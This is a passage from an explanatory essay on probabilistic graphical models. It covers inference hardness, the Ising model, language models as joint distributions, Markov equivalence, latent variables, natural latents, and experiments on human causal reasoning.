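Some networks are also easy because none of their table entries are too extreme. Huggins describes a later algorithm by Dagum and Luby that quickly gives relative approximations for such networks. Each value of a variable has a ratio between its largest and smallest probabilities in the table, and the greatest of these ratios must not grow too fast with the size of the network. In the sprinkler network the greatest ratio is 49, from the probabilities 0.98 and 0.02 for a wet pavement. In the dinner network it is infinite, because the conditions hold with probability 0 or 1. Huggins concludes that near-certain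 rules cause the difficulty, and these are also the rules that people find easiest to read.

Users may also need to know only whether a probability is above a threshold. For such applications, *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) replaces the threshold with a gap between a low and a high value. It shows that the decision can then be made efficiently with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any problem in NP in one step. In practice, programs that solve satisfiability problems can often, but not always, replace the oracle.

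A network with fifty guests and a variable for every possible condition on three of them has 156,800 conditions, each with an eight-row table. A reader may pick any set of these conditions and ask whether they can all hold at once. If, for every number of guests, there were a summary of reasonable length from which the reader could quickly work out the right answer, such summaries would give fast solutions to every problem in NP, with the summary as a permanent aid. Complexity theorists write the assumption that this is impossible as NP ⊄ P/poly, and they believe it about as firmly as they believe that P and NP differ. If they are right, then beyond some number of guests no such summary exists, even though every table is easy to read.

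A network can be too large for a person to work through by hand even when it is far below the size at which computers struggle. A ten-by-ten grid is one example.

### One number for a whole town

In an undirected model, the local tables contain factors rather than probabilities. For example, the variables might record whether each household flies a flag in a very large town laid out as a square grid. Each pair of next-door neighbours contributes a factor of eᴷ if they match and e⁻ᴷ if they differ. This is the two-dimensional Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets. Its only parameter is the coupling K, and every variable has a clear label.

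With K = 0.44, a matching pair has 2.41 times the weight of a differing one. Two households on their own would match 71% of the time. In the large grid, neighbours match about 85% of the time because they also influence each other through the other households, and about half the town flies a flag. With K = 0.45, the ratio rises only to 2.46, but about 87% of households make the same choice. The majority is equally likely to fly a flag or not.

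The change happens at K = ½ ln(1 + √2), or about 0.4407, and is perfectly sharp only in an infinite grid. Nobody could find it just by looking at the factors. Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional version, a single street, in 1924. He found no such change and wrongly concluded that higher dimensions would have none either. Rudolf Peierls argued in 1936 that two dimensions are different, but it took until 1944 for Lars Onsager to derive the normalising constant exactly for large grids, which showed how the change occurs. In 1952, C. N. Yang published the first proof of the formula behind the 87%.

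The street and the grid use the same factor, but their correlations change very differently with distance. With K = 0.5, the correlation between two households ten doors apart on the street is 0.0004, while in the grid it never drops below 0.83, however far apart the households are. Someone who knew K and the meaning of every variable could describe either distribution completely in one line and still make the same mistake as Ising.

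Text is more like the street, because its words form a single line. *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems* (2025) treats a language model that uses a fixed number of previous words as a one-dimensional system with local interactions. It argues that such a model cannot settle into a single stored pattern at any temperature above zero. If the model uses many thousands of previous words, though, this limit may matter only in texts far longer than anyone reads.

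### Language models as joint distributions

A language model defines a joint distribution over texts. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next word, or more exactly for each token, which is a word or part of one. The probability of a whole text is the product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Models that work this way are called autoregressive. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, point out that a Bayesian network is an autoregressive model for texts of fixed length. A language model is like a Bayesian network with no missing arrows, in which a neural network computes each table row when it is needed. Its variables hold ordinary words, which everyone can read without labels.

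A language model gives the probability of the next word directly, but the probability of a later word is hard to calculate. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love", which requires summing the probabilities of all texts of that length with that ending. If every word were independent of the others, a single lookup would be enough, but such a model would write badly.

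Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* that finding the exact distribution of the token K steps ahead takes about V^(K−1) evaluations of the model, where V is the number of possible tokens. GPT-2, an early language model, has 50,257 possible tokens, so the third token ahead takes 2.5 billion evaluations and the tenth about 2 × 10⁴². In a Markov chain with as many possible tokens, where each token depends only on the one before, elimination finds the distribution of the tenth token ahead in about 25 billion simple operations.

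Boyd and colleagues therefore estimate the answers. To find the probability that a sentence ends exactly K steps from now, they generate continuations in which the sentence cannot end before step K and must end at step K. For each step, they take the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens, and they weight the continuation by the product of these totals. For GPT-2, this reduced the variance of the estimates sixfold compared with ordinary sampling using the same amount of computation.

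Exact answers are intractable to compute in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves this with a model that can be described using the dinner guests. The model first writes a random 0 or 1 for each guest. If the list meets the host's conditions, the text ends there. Otherwise, the model adds one more symbol and stops. Every next-symbol probability is 0, ½ or 1. But the probability that the text ends right after the list is the fraction of lists that meet the host's conditions, which is 11/16 for the four guests and #P-hard to compute in general. Finding the most probable text is NP-hard.

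Pachet and Roy also identify constraints that remain easy to handle. Fixing the beginning of a text takes no extra computation, since the model continues from there. Constraints on the end, such as a line of exactly twelve syllables, are easy if the model's memory of the past has a limited number of states. Their proofs cover a broad class of models and don't show that any particular trained model is hard to analyse. The proofs suggest why language models often miss a required metre by one syllable, although ordinary errors could also explain that.

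Lin and colleagues prove that some distributions have next-word probabilities that are too hard to compute. One example is a distribution over texts that consist of a list of conditions followed by a guest list that satisfies them. Checking a finished text is easy, but giving the right probability that the first guest comes requires determining whether any acceptable list includes that guest. If NP ⊄ P/poly, no model can do this for all lengths unless its size or its computing time per word grows faster than any fixed power of the length. More training data wouldn't help, nor would accepting probabilities that are right only to within a constant factor.

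Some models avoid this limit, but each gives up some convenience. Energy-based models score whole texts, as the Ising model scores whole towns, and do not compute the normalising constant. When Lin and colleagues combined such a score with an ordinary language model, predictions improved slightly in every setting they tried. Other models write hidden intermediate text before each visible word. These are more powerful, but the probability of a visible answer is then a sum over all the hidden texts that could have come before it. The same applies to current models that reason at length before they answer, so a reader may follow every word of one chain of reasoning without learning how probable its conclusion was.

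Another approach is to compute the answer from a simpler model. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes how Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a chain of latent states that each produce one word, to imitate a language model. They can then compute the sum over all continuations by working backwards along the chain, as in the example of the frost and the power failure. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used this kind of simpler model to guarantee that a text meets a logical condition.

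Answers computed from the stand-in are exact for its own distribution, not for the language model's. When a sentence about firing someone broke off at "after just one", a standard hidden Markov model predicted nearly the same next words for a coach as for an employee. Yidou-Weng and colleagues then used the language model's representation of the sentence to set the hidden Markov model's starting state, which made "season" and "game" more likely for the coach. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 10–15%. In a test of steering a model away from toxic text, average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015.

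Whether a text reaches a given conclusion is harder to determine than whether it contains a given word, because it requires judging each continuation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* notes that using a neural network for this makes the sum over continuations intractable for a second reason, even when the network is a single neuron. Sampling still works for common conclusions, but if a model reaches a conclusion in only one out of a million continuations, it takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

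## How one distribution can be drawn as several different structures

The sprinkler network's distribution can be drawn with a different set of arrows from the five used in every example so far. A modeller could reverse some arrows or add others and recalculate the tables so that every configuration keeps its probability. A reader who sees only one version may mistake the modeller's choice for a fact about the variables.

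### Reversing an arrow

Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have an infection, and a test is positive for 90% of them and for 10% of the other patients. A network with an arrow from A (infected) to B (test positive) stores P(A) = 0.2, P(B | A) = 0.9 and P(B | not A) = 0.1. Multiplying these gives the joint distribution.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
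| Not infected | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

To draw the arrow from B to A instead, we divide by the column totals. The new network stores P(B) = 0.26, P(A | B) = 0.18/0.26 = 0.69 and P(A | not B) = 0.02/0.74 = 0.03. Apart from rounding, all four configurations have the same probabilities as before, so no amount of patient data could distinguish between the two networks. A laboratory checking the test would measure 0.9 and 0.1, while a doctor with a patient's result wants 0.69 or 0.03.

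Reversing arrows in a larger network can make the graph more complicated. If the garden model is built backwards, it starts with slippery pavement and then adds wet pavement, rain, sprinkler and season, with arrows to each new variable from the earlier ones it still depends on directly. The result has six arrows instead of five and needs thirteen numbers instead of eleven. One of the arrows runs from rain to sprinkler. The two are still independent within each season, but the graph no longer shows this, because the independence now depends on the exact numbers in the tables.

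A network with an arrow between every pair of variables can represent any distribution, whatever order the variables come in. Five variables have 120 possible orders, so every distribution over them can be drawn as at least 120 different graphs.

### Which graphs are interchangeable

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines them as equivalent if any distribution that makes every configuration possible and factorises along one graph also factorises along the other.

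Nobody has to compare the independences one by one. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl found a simple rule, which they state in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013), a paper first presented in 1990. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have:

- the same adjacencies, meaning that the same pairs of variables have an arrow between them, in either direction
- the same unshielded colliders, meaning variables where two arrows meet and no arrow joins the two variables they come from.

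For example, the chain rain → wet → slippery is equivalent to its reverse and to rain ← wet → slippery, because all three have the same links and no colliders. The graph rain → wet ← slippery also has these links, but it is not equivalent because wet is an unshielded collider.

In the full sprinkler network, under the rule, a modeller can reverse either of the season's two arrows, but not both, because reversing both would create an unshielded collider at the season. The other arrows must stay as they are. Wet pavement is an unshielded collider, since no arrow joins sprinkler and rain, so the arrows into it are fixed. Reversing the arrow from wet to slippery would add another unshielded collider at the wet pavement.

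That makes three equivalent graphs. In one of them, the arrows run from sprinkler to season to rain. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.25, and it is summer with probability 0.80 if the sprinkler is on and 0.40 if it is off. The other tables don't change. This network also has eleven numbers, and the answers to all 405 questions are the same, but its arrows make no sense as causes because a sprinkler doesn't affect the season.

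An equivalence class is a set of graphs that are all equivalent to one another. The number of graphs and the number of classes both grow very fast as variables are added.

| Labelled variables | Possible graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 11 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

Of the 25 graphs over three variables, one has no arrows, six have one, twelve have two and six have three. An arrow permits a dependence but doesn't require one, so five independent coin flips fit all 29,281 graphs over five variables.

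*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) counts the classes for up to ten variables. At ten, a class contains about 3.7 graphs on average, and about 27% of the classes contain only one. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) proves that the ratio of classes to graphs approaches a positive constant as the number of variables grows, and that the expected size of a random graph's class stays bounded.

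These averages understate the ambiguity of the networks people use. Most of the counted graphs have arrows between about half or more of all pairs of variables, while ALARM has arrows between only 7%. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) studied sparser random graphs, in which each possible arrow appears with a small probability p, and showed that the number of equivalent graphs grows at least almost exponentially in 1/p. In an extreme case, a hundred variables form fifty separate pairs. Each pair's arrow can point either way, so about 1.1 quadrillion graphs are equivalent.

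### Arrows and causes

Many readers take an arrow to mean that one thing causes another. Modellers encourage this by often drawing arrows from causes to effects. This tends to keep the graph sparse, as in the garden model, and gives tables that people can fill in from experience. The variables' names also suggest a causal story. Choudhry and colleagues cite research showing that people without expertise in statistics or the subject can see an illusion of causality in data.

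The difference between a causal arrow and a merely convenient one matters when someone intervenes by setting a variable's value from outside. In a causal network, an intervention removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the other variables' tables unchanged. Suppose someone forges a positive test result for a randomly chosen patient. If infection causes positive results, the probability that the patient is infected stays at 0.20. If the arrow from test to infection were causal, the probability would rise to 0.69.

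The equivalent garden networks differ in the same way. They give the same probabilities when someone only sees that the sprinkler is on, but not when the owner turns it on by hand on a random night. In that case, the probability of rain stays at 0.35 in the network with arrows from season to sprinkler and from season to rain, but falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20 in the network with arrows from sprinkler to season to rain.

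Learning about causes from observations requires assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, once its direct causes are known. This can fail if the model leaves out a common cause of two of its variables. Another is faithfulness, under which every independence in the distribution comes from the graph rather than from numbers that happen to cancel. Even with both assumptions and unlimited data, observations can identify only the equivalence class. In the garden example, they would determine the directions of the arrows into and out of the wet pavement, but not of the arrows connected to the season.

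The remaining directions have to come from other information. The owner could run the sprinkler on randomly chosen nights and count how often it rains, or note that summer begins before any particular summer night. Stronger assumptions about the form of the dependences can also help. In 2006, Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed that observations can determine every arrow if all effects are linear, the random disturbances are independent and don't follow a bell curve, and no common cause is missing.

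A reader can also infer directions from the labels, by recalling what causes what. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, tested how much structure a language model could infer this way. They gave OpenAI's o3 the names, descriptions and distributions of the variables in several standard networks, but no data on individual cases, and asked for the arrows. They scored each answer by the number of links someone would have to add, remove or reverse to correct it.

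The model recovered all eight arrows of ASIA perfectly in all five runs. For ALARM, which has 46 arrows, it needed 41.8 corrections on average, while a graph with no arrows would have needed 46. Three standard algorithms that learned from 100 cases needed between 46 and 50, so here the descriptions were at least as useful as a small data set. Both networks are old benchmarks that could have been in o3's training data, although Zhang and colleagues conclude from separate tests that their method's results come from reasoning rather than memory.

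The scoring ignores the direction of any arrow that can point either way within an equivalence class. In ASIA, a trip to Asia raises the probability of tuberculosis, but the arrow between the two can point either way, so a graph in which tuberculosis causes people to travel to Asia would also have received a perfect score.

### What happens when a variable is left out

Leaving out a variable can make a simple model look complicated. Suppose the disease with twenty symptoms from the earlier example affects 10% of patients, and each symptom occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. The network has twenty arrows and needs 41 numbers, and a reader can see its structure at a glance.

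Suppose the modeller leaves out the disease by summing over it. All 190 pairs of symptoms are then dependent, and observing any symptom raises the probability of any other from 0.17 to 0.43. Knowing some of the other symptoms doesn't make a pair exactly independent either, so a Bayesian network over the symptoms alone needs all 190 arrows, and over a million numbers instead of 41. Even if every symptom is well labelled, the network no longer includes the disease, which explains why the symptoms are dependent.

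Leaving out a variable does this much damage when it affects many others, but other omissions do less. Leaving slippery pavement out of the garden model changes nothing else, because no other variable depends on it. Leaving out wet pavement only means drawing the arrows from sprinkler and rain straight to slippery pavement.

A modeller who suspects a missing common cause can draw a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. Allowing these arrows adds ambiguity about which variables are linked. Equivalent graphs with only ordinary arrows always link the same pairs of variables and differ only in the arrows' directions. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* proves that when two-headed arrows are allowed, a random graph has on average exponentially many equivalents, each linking a different set of pairs.

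### Latent variables with more than one interpretation

Adding a latent variable can simplify a model, but the data may not determine what that variable is. Suppose the garden diary records only the sprinkler and the rain. Their dependence could be explained by the season or by whether the owner is at home.

| Value of the latent variable | Its probability | Sprinkler on | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
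| Summer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Winter | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Owner at home | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Owner away | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

In both models, sprinkler and rain are independent once the latent variable is known, and both models give exactly the original joint table, including the 0.05 probability of sprinkler and rain together. Infinitely many other latent variables would work, because each model has five adjustable numbers and the table has only three.

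Psychologists have long had this problem with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among test scores by a few latent factors. Suppose two independent factors, "verbal ability" and "numerical ability", fit the scores. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, fit equally well, and a researcher could call them "general ability" and "verbal preference". *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name factors and then imply that they "have a reality of their own". Everitt considered "verbal ability" only shorthand for the correlations among certain tests, though such a variable could still be useful in stating a theory.

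Independent component analysis tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones. If the mixing is linear and at most one source follows a bell curve, the method can recover the sources, except for their order and scale. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that this guarantee disappears when the mixing can be any nonlinear function. The reason takes three steps:

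1. Stretch or squeeze each source separately until it follows a standard bell curve.
2. Replace the two sources by their sum and difference, each divided by √2. These are again independent and follow the same bell curve.
3. Undo the stretching. The new sources are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each is a blend of both.

Different sources, combined by a different mixing function, can produce exactly the same recordings, so more data cannot show which sources are the real ones. In a model of photographs, one set of latent variables might correspond to age and hair length while another set blends the two, and both would produce the same photographs.

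In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues applied this kind of argument to neural networks meant to learn "disentangled" variables, one for each independent factor behind the data. They proved that learning such variables is impossible without some assumption about the models and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not reliably pick out the good models without data in which the true factors were known.

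Later work has found assumptions that are enough to recover the sources. In an approach that Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues developed in 2020, the model also receives an observed variable, such as the time of each recording. If the sources are independent given this variable, and their distributions change enough as it changes, the model can recover each source separately under certain further conditions, but not their order or scale. If age is among the true sources, at least one of the recovered sources will represent it, but someone still has to work out which.

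### Natural latents

Models with completely different internal structures can make the same predictions, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this problem in *Natural Latents* and ask when a latent variable in one model must have a counterpart in another. Yet people understand one another surprisingly well in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already narrowed down the possible meanings.

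Two agents, Alice and Bob, have models that give the same joint distribution over two observable variables. Each model has its own latent variable that satisfies mediation, which means the observables are independent given the latent. Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means either observable alone is enough to determine it.

If Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines it, whatever Bob's latent is. Either observable alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, so the observables share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. It may also contain much more. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

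Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use either observable as his latent, since conditioning on it trivially makes the two independent. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observable separately, which is the redundancy condition.

The season is not natural over one night's sprinkler and rain. Its entropy is 1 bit, and knowing whether the sprinkler ran reduces this only to 0.91 bits, which is why "owner at home" could replace it. Suppose instead that the observables are two thirty-night stretches from the same season, with the garden model's numbers unchanged. Either stretch then leaves less than 0.001 bits of uncertainty about the season. If Bob's model makes the same predictions and its latent accounts for all the dependence between the stretches, the theorem guarantees that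 this latent determines the season to within 0.002 bits. "Owner at home" can no longer replace the season, because it would predict that in half of all seasons the sprinkler never runs.

The guarantee holds for approximate natural latents because the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error, all in bits. Wentworth and Lorell give temperature as a physical example. Any sizeable region of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly, and regions far enough apart are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

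### What the theorem leaves open

Many pairs of variables have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observables are independent given something that each of them determines with certainty. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this requirement to information theory from the 1970s and shows that a little noise can break it. If one variable is a fair coin flip and the other is a copy of it, the flip is a natural latent. If a fresh random flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two variables still share 0.955 bits of information, but any latent that each of them determines with certainty carries no information.

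Approximation has limits as well. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates these limits for two noisy measurements that follow a joint bell curve. If the measurements are almost identical and the latent accounts for all their dependence, each measurement still lacks nearly half a bit of information about the latent that the other would add. Allowing some unexplained dependence reduces this missing information, but the larger of the two errors cannot go below about a fifth of a bit. The post finds the same half bit for a die of unknown bias that two people roll equally often, because the second person's rolls double the data, which adds half a bit however many rolls there were. A latent with a few distinct values, like the season, avoids this problem because enough data can determine its value almost completely.

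The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had already found a counterexample to a looser version, which allows small differences, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Two agents consider a channel that receives a million random bits. The first is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the second that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions are about 50 bits apart, yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's is empty.

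One reader replied that these agents can reasonably have different concepts because their beliefs are very different, much as a single decisive experiment can lead scientists to rethink a whole field. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. In the discussion of the online version of *Natural Latents*, a co-author accepted that the theorems are not always robust when predictions agree only approximately, and mentioned another version of the theory that partly avoids the problem.

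A looser definition lets the latent contain randomness of its own. Wentworth and Lorell once announced a proof that whenever such a latent exists, one without added randomness also exists, with total error at most about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In August 2026, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presented a new proof, found with the help of language models and checked by computer, with a factor of 1,771. Others soon reduced the factor to 96. Even then, if a latent with its own randomness has a total error of 0.01 bits, the proof guarantees only that one without added randomness exists with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information a true-or-false variable can hold. The best possible factor may be close to 2.

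Realistic models also have many latent variables, while the theorem is about one at a time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *A summary of Condensation* (2026) explains, handles models with many latents. It scores a model on every subset of the observables by adding up the entropies of the latents that contribute to that subset. A lower total is better, and the minimum is the subset's own entropy. For 36 points that form four clusters in two groups, a model with latents for the centres of the clusters and groups scores much better than one that generates each point from all the earlier ones, which scores badly on most subsets. If two models both score perfectly, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with those above it. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

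Critics have mostly attacked a broader idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that many different minds will arrive at the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes this prediction. *An ontology of representations* argues that the pressures towards shared concepts depend on the observer and on the scale at which it views the world. The theorem can be true even if the critics are right, since it applies only when two models agree on their predictions and a natural latent exists.

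A commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, which is a difficulty for the theorem itself. For example, a hospital's model might have a variable clearly labelled "in pain", but neither a patient's pulse nor a photograph of the patient's face determines its value. The variable is therefore not natural over those two observables, and another model could predict both equally well without anything corresponding to pain.

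## How well people reason about small labelled networks

The difficulties described so far come from the distributions themselves and would affect any reader. People also have limits of their own, some of which psychologists have measured using problems with only three to five plainly named variables.

### Interactions among four variables

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how large an interaction people can interpret. Each problem showed bar graphs of made-up data on an everyday topic, such as people's taste in cakes, next to an incomplete description that participants had to complete to match the graphs. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading this kind of data.

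In these problems, a variable interacts with others when its effect on an outcome depends on their values. The example below uses invented ratings out of ten.

| | Chocolate, iced | Chocolate, plain | Carrot, iced | Carrot, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Frozen | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Preference for fresh | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

People rate fresh cakes higher than frozen ones, and the gap is larger for carrot cakes than for chocolate. Among iced cakes, the gap is 5 points for carrot and 1 point for chocolate, a difference of 4. Among plain cakes, it is 3 points for carrot and 2 points for chocolate, a difference of 1. Because these differences are unequal, there is a three-way interaction between freshness, flavour and icing, and finding it takes all eight ratings. A four-way interaction takes sixteen ratings and a five-way interaction takes thirty-two.

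To rule out the possibility that harder problems took longer only because there was more to read, Halford and colleagues compared one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had the same number of bars and about the same amount of text. Accuracy and speed still fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). On five-way interactions, these experienced readers did no better than chance.

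Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure defined on four variables is at the limit of what people can process. In the theory behind the experiment, a problem's relational complexity is the number of variables a person has to relate to one another in a single step, so the limit applies only to one step of thought. Someone with a pencil could still calculate a five-way interaction by subtracting in stages, as in the cake example. But each stage replaces several numbers with one, so they could get the right figure without ever considering all five variables together.

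### Chunks and the number of variables

Outside the laboratory, people avoid the limit by grouping things into chunks. Boing Boing's *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), a news item about the experiment, gives the example of a baker who thinks "add all the eggs" instead of keeping track of each egg. This doesn't contradict the result, because Halford and colleagues chose problems that are hard to split into smaller ones. But a problem with many variables need not be hard if people can group them.

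Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, argue that complexity depends on how much a person must process at once, and that the total number of variables or relationships is a poor measure of it. They compared how well 294 students controlled four simulated systems by adjusting the systems' inputs. A promising measure of complexity was the largest number of things that any one output depended on.

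The closest equivalent in a Bayesian network is the largest number of parents that any variable has. By that measure the sprinkler network is easy, since no variable has more than two parents. A network with a thousand variables could be equally easy to read one table at a time, but answering questions about variables that are far apart requires combining tables.

Whether chunking helps with those questions depends on the graph. In the chain from frost to power failure, a reader can treat the pipe and the cellar as one chunk, because two numbers can replace them: the probability of a power failure with frost (0.14) and without it (0.08). In a ten-by-ten grid, the top five rows connect to the rest through ten variables. Replacing those rows exactly can take 1,024 numbers, too many for a reader to treat as one chunk.

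People can get good results without understanding the system they are controlling. Beckmann and Goode describe one way to do this, which is to repeat any adjustment that brought the system closer to the target and reverse any that didn't. Experiments that ask for probabilities test understanding more directly.

### Every question about three variables

Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, asked people all 27 questions of this kind that a three-variable network allows, counted in the same way as the 405 for the sprinkler network. In one version, participants learned that low interest rates and high trade deficits each cause low retirement savings. They read a description, saw a diagram with arrows, and then looked through 32 example economies.

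| Causes present | Savings low | Savings normal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 2 |
| Low interest rates only | 4 | 4 |
| High trade deficits only | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 8 |

Suppose savings are low and the trade deficit is unknown. Savings are low in 14 of the economies, and interest rates are low in 10 of those, so the probability of low interest rates is 71%. If trade deficits are normal, low interest rates are the only remaining explanation, and the probability rises to 100%. If trade deficits are high, they partly explain the low savings, so the probability falls from 71% to 60%. Participants gave their answers on a scale from 0 to 100%.

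| What participants learned about the other cause | Correct probability | Correct change | Average change in their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | | |
| It is absent | 100% | +29 points | +0.5 points |
| It is present | 60% | −11 points | +5 points |

On average, people did not explain away at all. When they learned that the other cause was present, their answers rose by 5 points instead of falling, although a rise this small could be chance. Learning that the only other cause was absent should have made them certain, but it barely changed their answers.

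Participants also made Markov violations, treating variables as dependent when the network makes them independent. Some learned about a common cause with two effects. When the cause was present, each effect occurred in 75% of cases whether or not the other did, but people thought one effect more likely when the other was present. They made the same mistake with chains, for which the researchers could use the same 32 cases because a chain and a common cause are Markov equivalent. Participants also judged the two causes of low savings to be related, although both were independent of each other in the examples.

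The answers were conservative as well. On average they were 4.9 percentage points closer to 50% than the correct ones.

These figures exclude participants whose average error was more than 18 points, which is the error someone would get by answering 50% to every question. Kolvoort and colleagues excluded 15 of 41 participants in this experiment for this reason, and 20 of 37 in an online repeat. Their analysis suggests that those people had not understood the task or had not followed the instructions. Similar experiments often lose about a third of their participants.

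Averages also hide how much one person's answers vary. In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* (Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues, 2024), 29 people answered questions about a common cause with two effects. They answered each kind of question 20 times, in different but logically equivalent forms, on topics from astronomy to sociology. A person's answers to the same kind of question typically differed from each other by 11 to 14 points.

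Answers of exactly 50% were most common when the evidence was mixed. That is the correct probability of the cause when one effect is present and the other is absent. But many people also answered 50% when they knew the cause was present and one effect was absent, and had to judge the probability of the other effect. The correct answer there is 80%, because the absence of one effect is irrelevant once the cause is known to be present.

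### A dozen imagined cases

One explanation of these errors is the mutation sampler, a model of reasoning by Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder. It assumes that people answer a question about probability by imagining a few cases and counting:

1. Start with a case that fits the causal story at a glance. If every cause promotes its effects, that is the case in which everything is present or the one in which everything is absent.
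2. Consider changing one variable. If the new case is at least as probable as the current one, move to it. If it is only a third as probable, move to it a third of the time.
3. Note which case this leads to, and repeat the second step about a dozen times.
4. Among the cases that match what is known, find the share in which the variable in question is present. If no case matches, answer 50%.

This procedure would give the correct answers with thousands of imagined cases, but with only a dozen, the starting point has too much influence. If each person imagines twelve cases, including the first, then for the common cause in the time-pressure study, "everything present" and "everything absent" together make up 62% of the imagined cases, compared with 56% of the 32 examples. When the cases from many such people are pooled, the probability of one effect given the cause and the other effect is 79%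 instead of 75%.

The default answer of 50% adds to the error. When the cause is present and the other effect is absent, only about 1.3 of the twelve imagined cases match on average, and often none do. The imagined reasoner then answers 50%, which pulls its average answer below 75%. It therefore violates the Markov condition in the same direction as real people.

In *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, Rehder (2025) used the model to predict when Markov violations should disappear. He taught 112 students about networks with four variables. In one network, interest rates affect trade deficits and retirement savings, and both affect job mobility. Once interest rates are known, trade deficits and retirement savings are independent as long as job mobility is unknown.

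When every cause promoted its effects, learning that one of the middle variables was present rather than absent raised people's estimates for the other by 9.6 points on average. For other students, Rehder changed one link so that the cause prevented its effect. No combination of values then fits all four links, so the sampler has no obvious starting point and should make no systematic error. The average error fell to 2.5 points, not significantly different from zero.

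With the unusual link, students no longer made this particular error, but their answers were less orderly overall. Even the best-fitting version of the model had an average correlation with their answers of about 0.72, compared with 0.81 when all the links were positive. This is evidence for the account based on starting points, and against the possibility that the unusual link made students think more carefully. The statistical comparison between samplers with and without preferred starting points adds little, because the two fitted almost equally well in these conditions.

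The time-pressure study is evidence against another part of the model. Participants had 6, 9 or 20 seconds to answer. The model predicts that people with less time imagine fewer cases, which should worsen both Markov violations and failures to explain away. It also predicts more answers of exactly 50%. None of these three effects appeared, although average error rose from 12.6 points with the 20-second deadline to 14.5 with the 6-second deadline.

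Of the three errors, only conservatism increased as time ran out. In the online repeat, people also rated their confidence. Low confidence went with conservative answers but not with Markov violations or failures to explain away, so feeling unsure gives people little warning of those two errors. Kolvoort and colleagues conclude that the three errors probably don't have a single cause.

### Hidden causes and forgotten variables

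People may also be reasoning about a larger network than the one they were shown. If they suspect that something unmentioned affects both retirement savings and trade deficits, they can reasonably treat the two as related even when interest rates are known. This answer would be wrong under the network they were given, though it may be correct about the real economy.

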